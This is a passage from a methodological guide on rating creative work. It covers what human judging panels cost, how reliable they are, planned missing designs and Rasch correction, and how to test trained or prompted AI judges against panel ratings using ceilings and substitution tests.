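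An experimenter comparing the average scores of two groups of writers can usually count both poems as a 4, but an editor looking for one memorable poem should read B. A scoring model would learn to give both poems a 4 if it were trained on panel means rather than on each judge's ratings.

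## What a panel costs and how to reduce the work

A panel's budget starts with one multiplication:

cost = products × judges × minutes per rating × pay per minute + recruitment + delay

The first four terms give the judges' wages. Recruitment includes finding the judges and preparing the products for them. Delay is what the project spends while waiting for the scores, such as an assistant's salary. If the task is new, judges must also rate technical execution and aesthetic appeal, which adds two ratings per product.

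The more reliable a researcher wants the panel's ratings to be, the more judges the panel needs. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, the number of judges is proportional to R / (1 − R), where R is the target reliability. This ratio is 4 for a target of .80, 9 for .90 and 19 for .95. Moving from .80 to .90 therefore multiplies the number of judges, and their total wages, by 2.25, regardless of how closely individual judges agree.

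### Documented fees and hours

Actual fees are hard to find, but *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026) reports what four human judges earned in 2016. The judges were two master's students, a postdoctoral researcher and a professional artist. They scored drawings, mathematical solutions and short stories, mostly from an experiment in Strasbourg. Each judge scored 360 products at €0.50 per product, so the panel cost €720, or €2 per product. They had up to 12 hours, or two minutes per product, so they earned at least €15 an hour. The paper does not report how long they took.

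These judges reached an alpha of .80 on the 240 products from Strasbourg, which implies a single-judge reliability of about .50. Reaching an alpha of .90 would take about nine such judges and cost about €1,620.

Rating short answers online is much cheaper. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid three raters $16 each to score 2,091 answers over two days, or less than a cent per rating.

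The most detailed budget is hypothetical. In *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty assume that a layperson rates 500 short answers an hour and is paid $10 an hour. Rating 5,000 answers would then take ten hours and cost $100 per rater, so three raters would cost $300 and ten $1,000. These figures exclude the time needed to instruct the raters.

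| Source | Ratings per judge | Pay per judge | Hours per judge | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addis and colleagues | 360 | €180 | Up to 12 | Fee and time limit observed |
| Hass and colleagues | 2,091 | $16 | Unknown, over two days | Fee observed |
| Forthmann and colleagues | 5,000 | $100 | 10 | Speed and pay assumed |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. At 500 answers an hour, the online raters would have worked for more than four hours and earned about $3.80 an hour. To earn $10 an hour, they would have had to score an answer every 2.75 seconds. A researcher who intends to pay $10 an hour should therefore budget about $42 per rater for a job of this size, unless a pilot shows that raters can work faster.

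None of these sources gives a fee for a full panel of professional experts. The artist in the Strasbourg study earned the same piece rate as the students. Baer and McKool call the technique "very resource intensive" and report that panels in Amabile's studies averaged just over ten judges. Cseh and Jeffries describe experts as expensive but give no amount.

Careful judging also takes much longer than 7.2 seconds per product. In Jeffries's study of graphic design, the professionals went through each set of 30 works three times and could take as long as they liked. The best way to estimate the cost of such a panel is to time one or two judges on a small sample and ask for their usual hourly rate.

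Experts can still be cheaper than students. Matching the reliability of the ten poets who rated haiku takes 37 students, so if both groups work at the same speed, the poets cost less as long as their hourly rate is under 3.7 times the students'. For short stories, where 105 students match ten writers, the writers could charge up to 10.5 times as much.

Researchers may have to recruit more than one panel for a single study. Luchini and colleagues collected 1,638 stories in 11 languages and needed a separate group of trained raters for each language, even though no language had more than 152 stories.

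How long a panel takes depends on how many hours of rating each judge has to do and on when the slowest judge finishes. Forthmann and colleagues give the example of an online study in which 1,000 people each think of ten uses for each of two objects. Rating all 20,000 answers would take each of four raters 40 hours, or a month at ten hours a week. The wages would total $1,600.

### Tired judges and complex responses

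A heavy workload can also make the ratings worse, but the evidence for this is uneven. Cseh and Jeffries find a hint of this effect in Amabile's first study, where longer rating sessions seemed to go with lower agreement. They suggest that judges with more products to keep in mind get tired and compare them less well. A direct test would have to vary session length while keeping the products the same.

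There is better evidence that raters agree less when they give one score to a person's whole list of ideas. Researchers use this method, known as snapshot scoring, to save time. Forthmann and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment led by Forthmann in which raters disagreed more when the lists were more complex.

Hass and colleagues tested snapshot scoring on answers from 80 people, who had suggested uses for a brick and a knife and imagined the consequences of two changes to the world, such as people no longer needing sleep. Three raters scored every answer separately, while another three gave one score to each person's whole list for a prompt. Each rater earned $16.

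| Task | Reliability, separate answers | Reliability, whole lists |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | .65 | .33 |
| Consequences | .52 | .33 |

These figures are for a person's average score across three raters and two prompts. They were calculated using generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the people being scored, the raters, the prompts and combinations of these. Different raters used the two methods, so some of the gap could be due to differences between the raters. In a student thesis, Kittel also found that raters agreed more when they scored ideas one at a time, but still considered snapshot scoring promising.

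Based on the published estimates, about 12 snapshot raters would be needed to reach the reliability of .65 that three raters achieved on uses for objects by scoring each answer separately. The 12 would give fewer scores in total, about 1,900 compared with 3,200, but would read four times as many answers. Snapshot scoring therefore saves little if the researcher has to hire more raters to make up for the lost reliability.

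### Avoiding unnecessary ratings

Many people give the same short answers, and judges need to rate each distinct answer only once. Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, analysed a study in which 298 people gave 22,064 answers to six tasks. Four raters scored only the 9,013 distinct answers, and everyone who had given the same answer received the same scores. At 500 answers an hour, this would have reduced each rater's work from 44 hours to 18.

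The earlier figure of 3,564 ratings per judge appears to come from this study. Cseh and Jeffries inferred it by assuming that each participant gave 12 responses in total. But Primi and colleagues report an average of 12 for each of the six tasks, so each judge probably made about 9,000 ratings.

Merging identical answers is safe, but merging similar ones requires judgement. "Doorstop" and "prop a door open" may be the same idea, but a more detailed version could deserve a higher score. Hass and colleagues left such answers separate and told raters to score similar ones consistently. Poems and drawings are almost never identical, so merging reduces the work only for short answers.

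If the aim is to measure how creative people are, a researcher can also get more from the same budget by using more tasks and fewer judges. The estimates from Hass and colleagues for uses of objects allow a comparison:

| Raters | Prompts per person | Lists of answers to rate, per person | Reliability of a person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | .65 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | .69 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | .71 |
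| 3 | 4 | 12 | .79 |

The third column counts each list of answers once for every rater who scores it. Using one rater and four prompts works slightly better than using ten raters and two prompts, and takes a fifth of the work. This is because people who think of good uses for a brick may not think of good uses for a knife, and adding raters doesn't correct for that. With three raters and two prompts, this unevenness between prompts accounts for almost 80% of the error.

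A single rater is still a bad idea, because nobody can check whether another rater would agree. Extra prompts also take up participants' time, and they don't help measure how creative a particular poem is. Only more or better judges can reduce the error in that case.

### Planned missing designs

In most studies, every judge rates every product. A planned missing design gives each judge only some of the products, with overlap between the judges' assignments. A statistical model can then account for the planned gaps in the data.

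Suppose six editors are available to rate 300 short stories, each story takes three minutes, and each editor charges $30 an hour. If every editor reads every story, each works 15 hours and the wages total $2,700. If the researcher decides that four ratings per story are enough, 20 stories can be randomly assigned to each of the 15 possible groups of four editors. Each editor then reads 200 stories in ten hours, any two editors have 120 stories in common, and the wages fall to $1,800.

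Fewer ratings per story lower reliability somewhat. If a single editor's reliability is .45, six ratings per story would give .83 and four would give .77, provided the analysis corrects for some editors being stricter than others.

That correction is possible because the editors read some of the same stories. As with products shared between two studies, a one-point gap on the 120 stories that two editors both read suggests that one of them is stricter. If three editors rated the first 150 stories and the other three rated the rest, the researcher could not compare all six this way. Assigning the stories at random would make the two halves similar on average, but one half could still be better than the other.

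Hiring four editors to read everything would also cost $1,800 in wages and give the same expected reliability, with no need for a correction. But the planned missing design cuts each editor's work by a third, so the scores arrive sooner, and it includes the tastes of six people instead of four. Six editors willing to work for ten hours may also be easier to find than four willing to work for 15.

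Forthmann and colleagues build their designs in much the same way. They list every possible combination of raters, divide the answers equally among the combinations, and assign any left over at random. They can then add or remove one rating for a random share of the answers, so the average can be, say, 3.2 ratings per answer. This lets them fit the design to a budget more closely than a complete design, which can only go from three ratings per answer to four.

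They also mention a design by Guillaume Fürst in which two of five raters scored every answer and the other three split the work so that two of them scored each answer. The two full-time raters' scores link all the data, but those raters' workload is not reduced.

The Consensual Assessment Technique asks judges to compare each product with the rest of the set, which is harder when the products are split among judges. An editor who reads 200 randomly chosen stories out of 300 will still have a good idea of the range, but a judge who sees eight poems out of 40 may not see any of the best ones, and may give a 6 to a poem that would otherwise have received a 4. With small sets, it is safer for every judge to rate every product. If participants produce several answers each, the researcher should spread each person's answers across different judges, so that nobody's score depends on a strict pair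 of judges.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool for correcting such data is the many-facet Rasch model. It treats each rating as the result of several influences, or facets, and estimates them all together. Primi and colleagues use a version with three facets, for people, tasks and raters:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the person receives the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of getting the higher of the two.
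- θₙ (theta) is the creativity of person n. A higher value makes higher scores more likely.
- βᵢ (beta) is the difficulty of task i. Some prompts make it harder to think of something creative.
- αⱼ (alpha) is the severity of rater j. It has no connection with Cronbach's alpha.
- τₖ (tau) is the difficulty of moving up to the score k from the one below. The step from 3 to 4 may be harder than the step from 1 to 2.

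If each writer contributes one poem and everyone has the same task, β drops out and θ is simply the creativity of the poem.

In one of the studies that Primi and colleagues analysed, the most lenient of three raters had a severity of −1.18 and the strictest had a severity of .64. If the person and the task have values of zero, and the step between two scores has a difficulty of zero, the log odds of the higher score are 1.18 for the lenient rater and −.64 for the strict one. The lenient rater therefore has a 76% chance of giving the higher score, and the strict rater has a 35% chance.

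Once the model has estimated every value, it can calculate a "fair average" for each person, which is the score they could expect from a rater of average severity on a task of average difficulty. The fair average is on the original rating scale, so readers can interpret it like an ordinary average.

This model is simpler than most versions of judge response theory, described earlier, because it assumes that all raters are equally good at telling creative work from uncreative work. It therefore needs only one estimate per rater, which helps when data are scarce, but it cannot correct a careless judge's ratings. The version above also assumes that a rater is equally strict with every task and every group of people, an assumption Primi and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

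### How many ratings can be left out

Primi and colleagues tested the correction on two studies with complete ratings by deleting some of the ratings and comparing the resulting scores with those from the full data.

The first study had 132 people write two metaphors each, which three raters scored from 1 to 5. In one test, the researchers deleted one rater's scores, leaving 67% of the data. In the other, they kept all three raters' scores for 20 people and only one rater's scores for everyone else, leaving 43%.

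In the second study, four raters had scored 22,064 answers from 0 to 3. The researchers first kept only two raters' scores for each person, using all six possible pairs of raters. They then also deleted the scores for three of each person's six tasks, leaving a quarter of the data.

The table shows the correlation between people's scores from the reduced data and their corrected scores from the full data. The last column gives the calculated correlation if all the ratings were random numbers.

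| Study | Ratings kept | With correction | Without correction | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | 67% | .93 | .90 | .82 |
| Metaphors | 43% | .74 | .74 | .61 |
| Six idea tasks | 50% | .95 | .79 | .71 |
| Six idea tasks | 25% | .74 | .64 | .50 |

The values in the random-number column are high because the full scores include the ratings used in the reduced scores. The average of two ratings will resemble the average of all three even if the ratings are random, so the .93 for metaphors is less impressive than it looks. It also doesn't test a planned missing design, because the two remaining raters scored everything.

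The second study's result with half the ratings is much stronger. Different pairs of raters scored different people, and correcting for the raters' severity raised the correlation from .79 to .95. With all the ratings, the correction made almost no difference because the same four raters had scored everyone.

Other results from the second study aren't affected by overlapping data. The median reliability of people's scores was .90 with all the ratings, .80 with half and .75 with a quarter. With half the ratings and the correction, the scores had nearly the same correlations with outside measures, including creative achievement, as they did with all the ratings. With a quarter, those correlations were noticeably weaker.

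Researchers with fewer answers per person probably can't cut as many ratings. People in the second study gave an average of 74 answers, so each score was based on about 150 ratings even with half the ratings removed. In the metaphor study, each score was based on only six ratings to begin with, and its reliability was .46. When most people's scores came from a single rater, the correction did not help, even though the raters differed greatly in severity.

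In both studies, the raters completed all their ratings before the researchers deleted some of them. If shorter assignments keep raters fresher, a real planned missing design could do better than these tests suggest, but neither study could show this.

### Simulating a panel before hiring it

Before paying for new ratings, researchers can estimate how many they need. Forthmann and colleagues do this with judge response theory, simulating judges from a small set of existing ratings.

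The analysis began with 3,236 suggested uses for a box and a rope, which three psychology students had rated from 1 to 5. The generalized partial credit model fitted best. Like the Rasch model, it describes the odds of each score against the one below, but it also gives each rater a discrimination value, here .72, 1.83 and .77. When an answer's creativity rises by one unit, the odds of the next higher score double for the first rater and increase sixfold for the second, who was also by far the strictest.

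The researchers then simulated 1,000 answers with known true creativity, and new raters whose discrimination and strictness varied over roughly the range found in the three students. They generated the raters' scores, removed those not included in the design, and estimated each answer's creativity from the rest. They repeated this 500 times for each of 74 designs and recorded each design's average correlation between estimated and true creativity, aiming for at least .80.

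Three ratings per answer fell slightly short of that target, whether the ratings came from three, four or five raters. Four ratings exceeded it. The designs in between show how much a researcher with four raters could save, at the assumed speed and pay:

| Average ratings per answer | Cost for 1,000 answers | Hours per rater | Correlation with true creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | $80 | 2.0 | .832 |
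| 3.8 | $76 | 1.9 | .828 |
| 3.6 | $72 | 1.8 | .819 |
| 3.4 | $68 | 1.7 | .808 |
| 3.2 | $64 | 1.6 | .804 |

Leaving out a fifth of the ratings lowers the correlation by less than .03. The largest saving Forthmann and colleagues report is 22.5%, for a design that collects three ratings per answer and adds a fourth for 20% of the answers. They calculate that this design costs $62.12, but 3,200 ratings at their assumed speed cost $64, a saving of 20%. In the online study with 20,000 answers, this would save $320 in total and eight hours of work for each rater.

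Reliability is the square of this correlation, so the target of .80 corresponds to a reliability of only .64, below the customary minimum of .70. Reaching .70 requires a correlation of about .84, slightly higher than even four complete sets of ratings achieved on average. A researcher can therefore get these savings only by accepting fairly rough scores for individual answers. Scores for people would be more reliable, because they average several answers.

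The choice of raters also matters more than the design. Across the 500 repetitions, the correlation had a standard deviation of about .11, several times the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. A panel with two raters who have poor discrimination could fall well short of .80 even with complete data, and a good panel could exceed .80 with fewer ratings.

The simulated raters are also based on only three real raters, all students who judged uses for two objects. Forthmann and colleagues recommend repeating every step for a different task or type of judge, and have published the code to do so. They expect larger savings with experts such as architects, because each rating costs more. But a study with a few dozen designs may not have enough data for the model, so the Spearman-Brown formula with a pilot estimate of single-judge reliability would be a better choice.

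After the real ratings arrive, the researcher should refit the model and check whether the scores are as reliable as the simulation predicted. Keeping part of the budget in reserve until then is sensible. If reliability is too low, that money can pay for another rating of each product, preferably from a judge who has not seen it.

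## How to test an automated judge against a panel

An automated judge can be a trained scorer, which is a model fitted to human creativity ratings, or a prompted judge, which is a general language model that simply receives a request for scores. The same test works for both:

1. Recruit a panel suited to the products, collect its ratings and calculate its reliability.
2. Keep the test products, and the panel's ratings of them, out of the machine's training.
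3. Give the machine the instructions and information that the judges had.
4. Correlate the machine's scores with the panel mean.
5. Report a confidence interval for that correlation.

A scorer trained on hundreds of uses for a brick will score another use for a brick more accurately than a use for a rope. A researcher who plans to apply it to new objects should therefore test it on objects left out of its training, not just on new answers about the same objects. With a prompted judge, a researcher who tries five wordings of the prompt on the test poems and reports the best result has similarly fitted the judge to the test, so the wording should be chosen using other poems. Language models may also have been trained on published poems and their ratings, so new, unpublished work is the safest test material.

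The third step includes letting the machine compare the products with one another, as the human judges do. If the set is too large for one session, the researcher can divide it into random batches. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, a 2026 study, used a similar approach, in which six language models rated 1,103 ideas in batches, five times each. Reshuffling the batches between runs prevents an idea from always being compared with the same ones.

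For the last two steps, suppose a machine's scores for the 205 science fiction haiku correlate .60 with the mean ratings of the ten poets. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .50 to .68, assuming the poems are independent. If each writer had contributed several poems, the researcher should instead draw repeated random samples of writers and see how much the correlation varies.

### The ceiling and the one-more-expert yardstick

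A correlation of .60 between an automated judge and a panel is hard to interpret without knowing the highest correlation possible. Even a perfect automated judge would not reach 1, because the panel mean contains the human judges' errors. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) derives two benchmarks that account for this, and they apply equally well to creativity scoring.

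As in the formulas for the intraclass correlation, P is the variance between products and E is the variance of one judge's errors. The mean of k judges' ratings has variance P + E/k and reliability R = P / (P + E/k).

A perfect machine would produce the error-free scores, which have a variance of P. Their covariance with the panel mean is also P, since the judges' errors are unrelated to them. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together, so the ceiling is:

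P / √(P × (P + E/k)) = √R

One further expert would add errors of their own, so that expert's scores have a variance of P + E. The covariance with the panel mean is still P, because the new errors are unrelated to the old ones. If r is the reliability of a single judge, P / (P + E), the expected correlation is:

P / √((P + E) × (P + E/k)) = √(r × R)

For the ten poets, R is .832 and r is .33. The ceiling is therefore .91, and one more poet of the same kind would be expected to correlate .52 with their mean. Replacing r with the reliability of a larger group gives the figures in between:

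| Scores compared with the ten poets' mean | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One further poet | .52 |
| Mean of two further poets | .64 |
| Mean of three | .71 |
| Mean of five | .77 |
| Mean of ten | .83 |
| A perfect machine | .91 |

A machine that correlates .60 does better than one typical poet, not quite as well as two, and much worse than another panel of ten. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, call the smallest number of people whose combined judgment matches a machine its "rater equivalence". They developed the idea for classifiers, but by this calculation the machine's rater equivalence would be two. Its lead over one poet is not quite certain, since the interval from .50 to .68 includes the typical poet's .52.

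Both benchmarks can be calculated from published reliabilities. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge*, three human evaluators rated the 1,103 ideas. The intraclass correlation was .45 for a single evaluator and .71 for the mean of the three. To match a fourth evaluator, a model's scores would have to correlate about .57 with that mean, and the correlation could not be expected to exceed .84.

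### Correcting for unreliability

Dividing the machine's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well it would agree with an unlimited number of similar judges. For the haiku, the machine's estimate is .60 / .91 = .66. A single poet's is .52 / .91 = .58, so the correction raises both figures without changing their order.

Comparing a corrected correlation with an uncorrected one causes confusion. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of second-language speech, warns against this. Its scorer had a corrected correlation of .83 for fluency, but the human standard was an uncorrected .60 to .62.

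The correction also makes it easier to compare tests that used panels of different sizes. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's predictions of how safe places looked correlated .26 with people's mean ratings. The ceiling was .74, which gives a corrected correlation of .36. With one rating per image, the ceiling would have been .37 and the model's correlation about .13. With ten ratings per image, the ceiling would have been .78 and the correlation about .28.

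The formula needs adjusting if some products have more ratings than others. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) calculates the variance of each product's ratings, divides it by the number of ratings, and averages the results over all products. Subtracting this average from the variance of the products' mean ratings gives an estimate of P. The ceiling is the square root of the ratio of P to the variance of the mean ratings. Cumlin advises having at least 50 products and three ratings of each. The method counts differences in judges' strictness as error, so it suits panels whose members rated different products, but it sets the ceiling slightly too low if every judge rated every product.

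### An easier standard than it looks

Many studies compare the machine's correlation with the panel mean to the average correlation between two judges. This favours the machine, because a mean contains less noise than one person's ratings. Ratings from two of the ten poets would correlate only about .33, so a machine's correlation with the panel mean could be well above that figure and still be lower than an eleventh poet's.

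Uto found such a case in 2,571 essays by English learners, measuring agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Agreement between two human raters averaged .50, and a standard trained model reached .54 against the raters' mean score. But another human rater could have been expected to reach .58, and the ceiling was .82.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) used a language model to rate suggestions for the alternate uses task. For originality, its scores correlated .635 with the mean of two trained raters, who correlated .669 with each other. The paper describes this as about 95% of the human ceiling. By Uto's formulas, a third rater should correlate about .73 with the two raters' mean, and a perfect machine about .90. The model's .635 is 87% of the first figure and 71% of the second.

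### When the assumptions fail

Both yardsticks assume that the judges are equally good and make independent errors. If some poets are much better judges than others, .52 describes a typical poet but may be far below what the best one could achieve. The second yardstick is therefore worth measuring directly, by correlating each judge's ratings with the mean of the others. In the study of second-language speech, which had 80 raters, the formula gave .60 and direct measurement gave .62.

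The machine and the left-out judge should each be compared with the mean of the same number of people. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports that an automated judge of images correlated .70 with the mean of four people, while each person correlated .59 to .66 with the mean of the other three. A mean of three is noisier than a mean of four, and correcting for that would lower the machine's correlation to about .68, still slightly higher than any person's.

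Judges' errors are not independent if the judges have influenced one another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes three experts who rated news summaries twice, the second time while able to see one another's first scores. Their agreement rose from .41 to .71 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. A yardstick based on the second round is likely to be too high and would make an automated judge look worse than it is.

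Judges can also share a bias, such as a taste for polished wording, without conferring. A machine with the same bias could reach .91, while one without it would score lower despite giving more valid ratings. Uto notes that shared biases can make the real ceiling lower than the calculated one.

### Repeated runs are not a panel

Common errors in test design can make an automated judge look better than it is, and the test of ChatGPT by Addis and colleagues contains several. One is to run a model many times, treat each run as a judge, and report the resulting alpha as agreement among judges.

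High agreement between runs shows that a model's scores are stable. A poet who rated the same haiku 20 times, with no memory of the earlier ratings, might be just as consistent and still have unusual taste. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, the reliability of a single run was .85 for GPT-5.5 and .94 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figure for a single human expert was .20, but that measured how far one expert's ratings could stand in for another's. Averaging more runs does not remove a bias that every run shares. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that repetition made the estimate of each model's score more precise, but the scores were still wrong in a direction particular to that model.

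Stability is still worth reporting because some models lack it. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found agreement between runs of only .27 to .56 for three models that judged chatbot answers. Unstable scores lower the highest correlation a machine can reach with the panel. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates this ceiling by multiplying the panel's reliability by the machine's and taking the square root. With a panel reliability of .832 and a single-run reliability of .56, the ceiling is .68, compared with .91 if the machine's scores were perfectly stable. Averaging several runs would recover some of the difference.

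Using different models only partly solves the problem, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of .39, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reported about 3.5 for ten models. Neither study used creativity ratings, so the numbers may differ for poems, but researchers should not assume that nine models are equivalent to nine independent judges.

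### A high alpha after the machine joins

Another weak test is to add the machine to the panel, or substitute it for one judge, and check that alpha is still high. With a large panel, almost any machine will pass. If an eleventh judge gave the haiku random scores, with the same spread as the poets' scores, alpha would fall only from .832 to about .80. If the random scores replaced those of one of the ten poets, alpha would be about .78, still well above the customary minimum of .70. If the replacement were instead a machine that correlated .60 with the panel, alpha would be about .84. Replacing a poet with a useless judge therefore gives an alpha only about .06 lower than replacing the poet with a machine that is better than a typical poet.

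Substituting the automated judge for a human one is more informative with a small panel, because each judge has more influence on alpha. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that when a language model replaced one human rater, agreement did not fall on 91 of 103 essay-scoring criteria. But this count does not show how large a drop could have gone undetected by chance. The study recommends checking the machine against human ratings for every task and criterion.

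Two published tests are better at checking whether a machine can replace a human judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out each judge in turn. For every product, it checks whether the machine's score or the left-out judge's score is closer to the remaining judges' scores. It then compares how often each is at least as close as the other, with a small allowance for the machine because human ratings cost more. The machine passes if it wins a significance test against at least half the judges, after a correction for running several tests. The method needs at least three judges and 50 to 100 products.

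That version requires a fixed group of judges, which rules out many planned missing designs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of products, picks several human ratings of each, and replaces one of those ratings with the machine's. The machine passes if there is 95% confidence that agreement has not fallen by more than a set margin. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth of its original value. If human agreement is .40, disagreement is .60 and may rise to .66, so agreement may fall to .34.

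Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough. With the standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of five methods for each combination raised this to 95. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below .20, because there is then little shared judgment for a machine to preserve. Passing either test means the machine can take the place of one judge, not that it can replace the panel.

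### Pooled tasks, level and spread

Combining different kinds of products can create a correlation between the judges' and the machine's scores even when there is none within each kind. Suppose the judges and the machine both rate stories two points higher than poems on average, but their scores are otherwise unrelated. With equal numbers of stories and poems and a standard deviation of 1 within each type, the correlation is zero for poems, zero for stories and .50 for the two together, solely because both score stories higher.

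Pooling can also hide real agreement if the judges are harsher on one task and the machine is not. Calculating a separate correlation for each task avoids this, as does subtracting each task's average from both sets of scores before combining them. The same applies to different objects in the alternate uses task.

A correlation ignores how high the scores are and how widely they spread. Uto gives an approximate formula for agreement that takes both into account:

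agreement = correlation × 2 × s × t / (s² + t² + d²)

Here s and t are the standard deviations of the machine's scores and the panel means, and d is the difference between their averages. The poets' mean ratings had an average of 3.09 and a standard deviation of .90. If a machine's scores correlated .60 with those ratings but had an average of 4.09 and a standard deviation of .45, agreement would be only .24. With an average of 3.09 and the same standard deviation of .45, agreement would be .48.

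Differences in level and spread, like differences in strictness among human judges, matter if there is a cut-off or if people rate some products and the machine rates others. The researcher can usually correct them with a straight-line adjustment estimated on products outside the test. The two substitution tests compare the scores themselves, so a machine that scores higher than the panel may fail them until the researcher adjusts its scores.

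### Too few products

A correlation of .60 based on ten products has a 95% confidence interval from about −.05 to .89, so the machine could be useless or close to the ceiling. With 50 products, the interval is .39 to .75, which is enough to rule out a useless machine but not to show whether it beats one poet. Showing that it does would take about 320 poems, which would raise the lower end of the interval above .52.

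That figure is calculated as if .52 were exact, but .52 is also an estimate. A better method is to resample the poems, use each resample for both the machine and the left-out judges, and compute an interval for the difference between their correlations. Scoring each poem 20 times with the machine does not reduce the number of poems needed, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few poems.

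### The wrong panel

A machine's ratings can agree closely with novices' ratings and hardly at all with experts'. In the haiku study by Kaufman and colleagues, a machine that perfectly captured the students' shared taste would correlate about .97 with their mean ratings but only .22 with the poets'. Testing it only against the students' ratings would not reveal its weak agreement with the poets.

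Narayanan found the reverse pattern when a language model scored 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. Across four qualities, such as coherence and relevance, the model's scores correlated .43 to .61 with the experts' mean ratings and .03 to .07 with the crowdworkers'. Scores from larger versions of the model matched the experts' ratings more closely, but did not match the crowdworkers' any better.

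Each crowdworker's ratings correlated about .62 with the mean of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Because both panels were reliable, correcting for unreliability would have changed little. The experts' mean ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the machine did. The two panels followed different procedures, so expertise may not be the only reason for the gap, and the study used summaries rather than creative writing. It still shows why researchers who report that a machine "agrees with humans" have to specify which humans they mean.

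### Checking against outside measures

A panel measures creativity imperfectly, so an automated judge should also be tested in ways that do not depend on the panel. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments* did this with 300 people who completed five alternate uses tasks. Human raters and five language models scored the answers. CLAUS and OCSAI were built for scoring creativity, while GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 were general-purpose models.

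The study then correlated the human and machine scores with external criteria. The general-purpose models' scores correlated as strongly as the human raters' scores or slightly more strongly, especially when each person's score used only their three highest-rated answers. *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, by Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues, compared several ways of combining a person's answers, partly to reduce the advantage of people who give more answers.

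Agreement with the panel could not have established this result. Let a be the correlation between the machine and the panel, and b the correlation between the panel and an outside measure. The machine's own correlation with the outside measure can lie anywhere between these limits:

a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

If the panel correlates .30 with people's later creative achievements and the machine correlates .90 with the panel, the machine's correlation with achievement could be anything from −.15 to .69. The extremes are unlikely, but a machine that agrees very closely with the panel could still fail to capture what made the human ratings useful, or predict achievement better than they do. If the machine correlates only .60 with the panel, the possible range widens to between −.58 and .94.

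Even with 300 people, a machine's slight advantage over human raters may be due to chance. It may also come from something other than creativity. For example, the machine's scores and the outside measure will correlate if both favor people with large vocabularies. Researchers can check this by controlling for vocabulary and for the length and number of answers. The study covers only short answers to the alternate uses task.

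### What to report

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of their use in creativity research, points out that published intraclass correlations take different forms and that most studies do not specify which. A report of a machine test should include:

- who the judges were, how many there were, what they were told and whether they worked alone
- the reliability of the panel mean and of one judge, with the form of any intraclass correlation
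- the number of products, tasks and makers, and how the researcher kept the test products out of training and prompt selection
- the model's version, full prompt, settings, batch size and number of runs, with agreement between runs given separately
- the correlation with the panel mean for each task, with a confidence interval
- the ceiling, the one-more-expert yardstick, and the correlation before and after correction
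- the average and standard deviation of both sets of scores
- how both sets of scores correlate with at least one outside measure

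## Scoring models trained on human ratings

A trained scorer is a model that learns from products people have already rated to predict a panel's average ratings. The researcher then tests its predictions on rated products left out of the training.

Luchini and colleagues did this with 997 English stories by 153 people. Each story had five sentences and had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". There were seven such prompts, and four raters had scored the stories. The researchers divided them into four groups:

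| Group | Stories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 598 | Fitting the model |
| Validation | 83 | Choosing the training settings |
| Held-out stories | 172 | Testing new stories on familiar prompts |
| Held-out prompt | 144 | Testing stories on an unfamiliar prompt |

They started with RoBERTa, a language model already trained to fill in missing words in books, news articles and web pages. They added a final layer that turns the model's representation of a story into a single number. For each training story, the software computed the squared difference between this number and the average human rating, then slightly adjusted the model's 123 million parameters to reduce it. This extra training, called fine-tuning, went through the 598 stories 25 times.

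The researchers used the validation stories to decide how many passes to make and how large each adjustment should be. The model's scores correlated .88 with the ratings of these stories, but that figure overstates its accuracy because the researchers had chosen the settings to suit them. The correlation was .81 for the held-out stories and .80 for the held-out prompt.

Neither test measures how well the model scores stories by new writers. The researchers split the data by story rather than by writer, so almost every writer in the test groups also had stories in the training group, and the model may have learned something about their styles. Keeping all of a writer's stories in the same group would prevent this.

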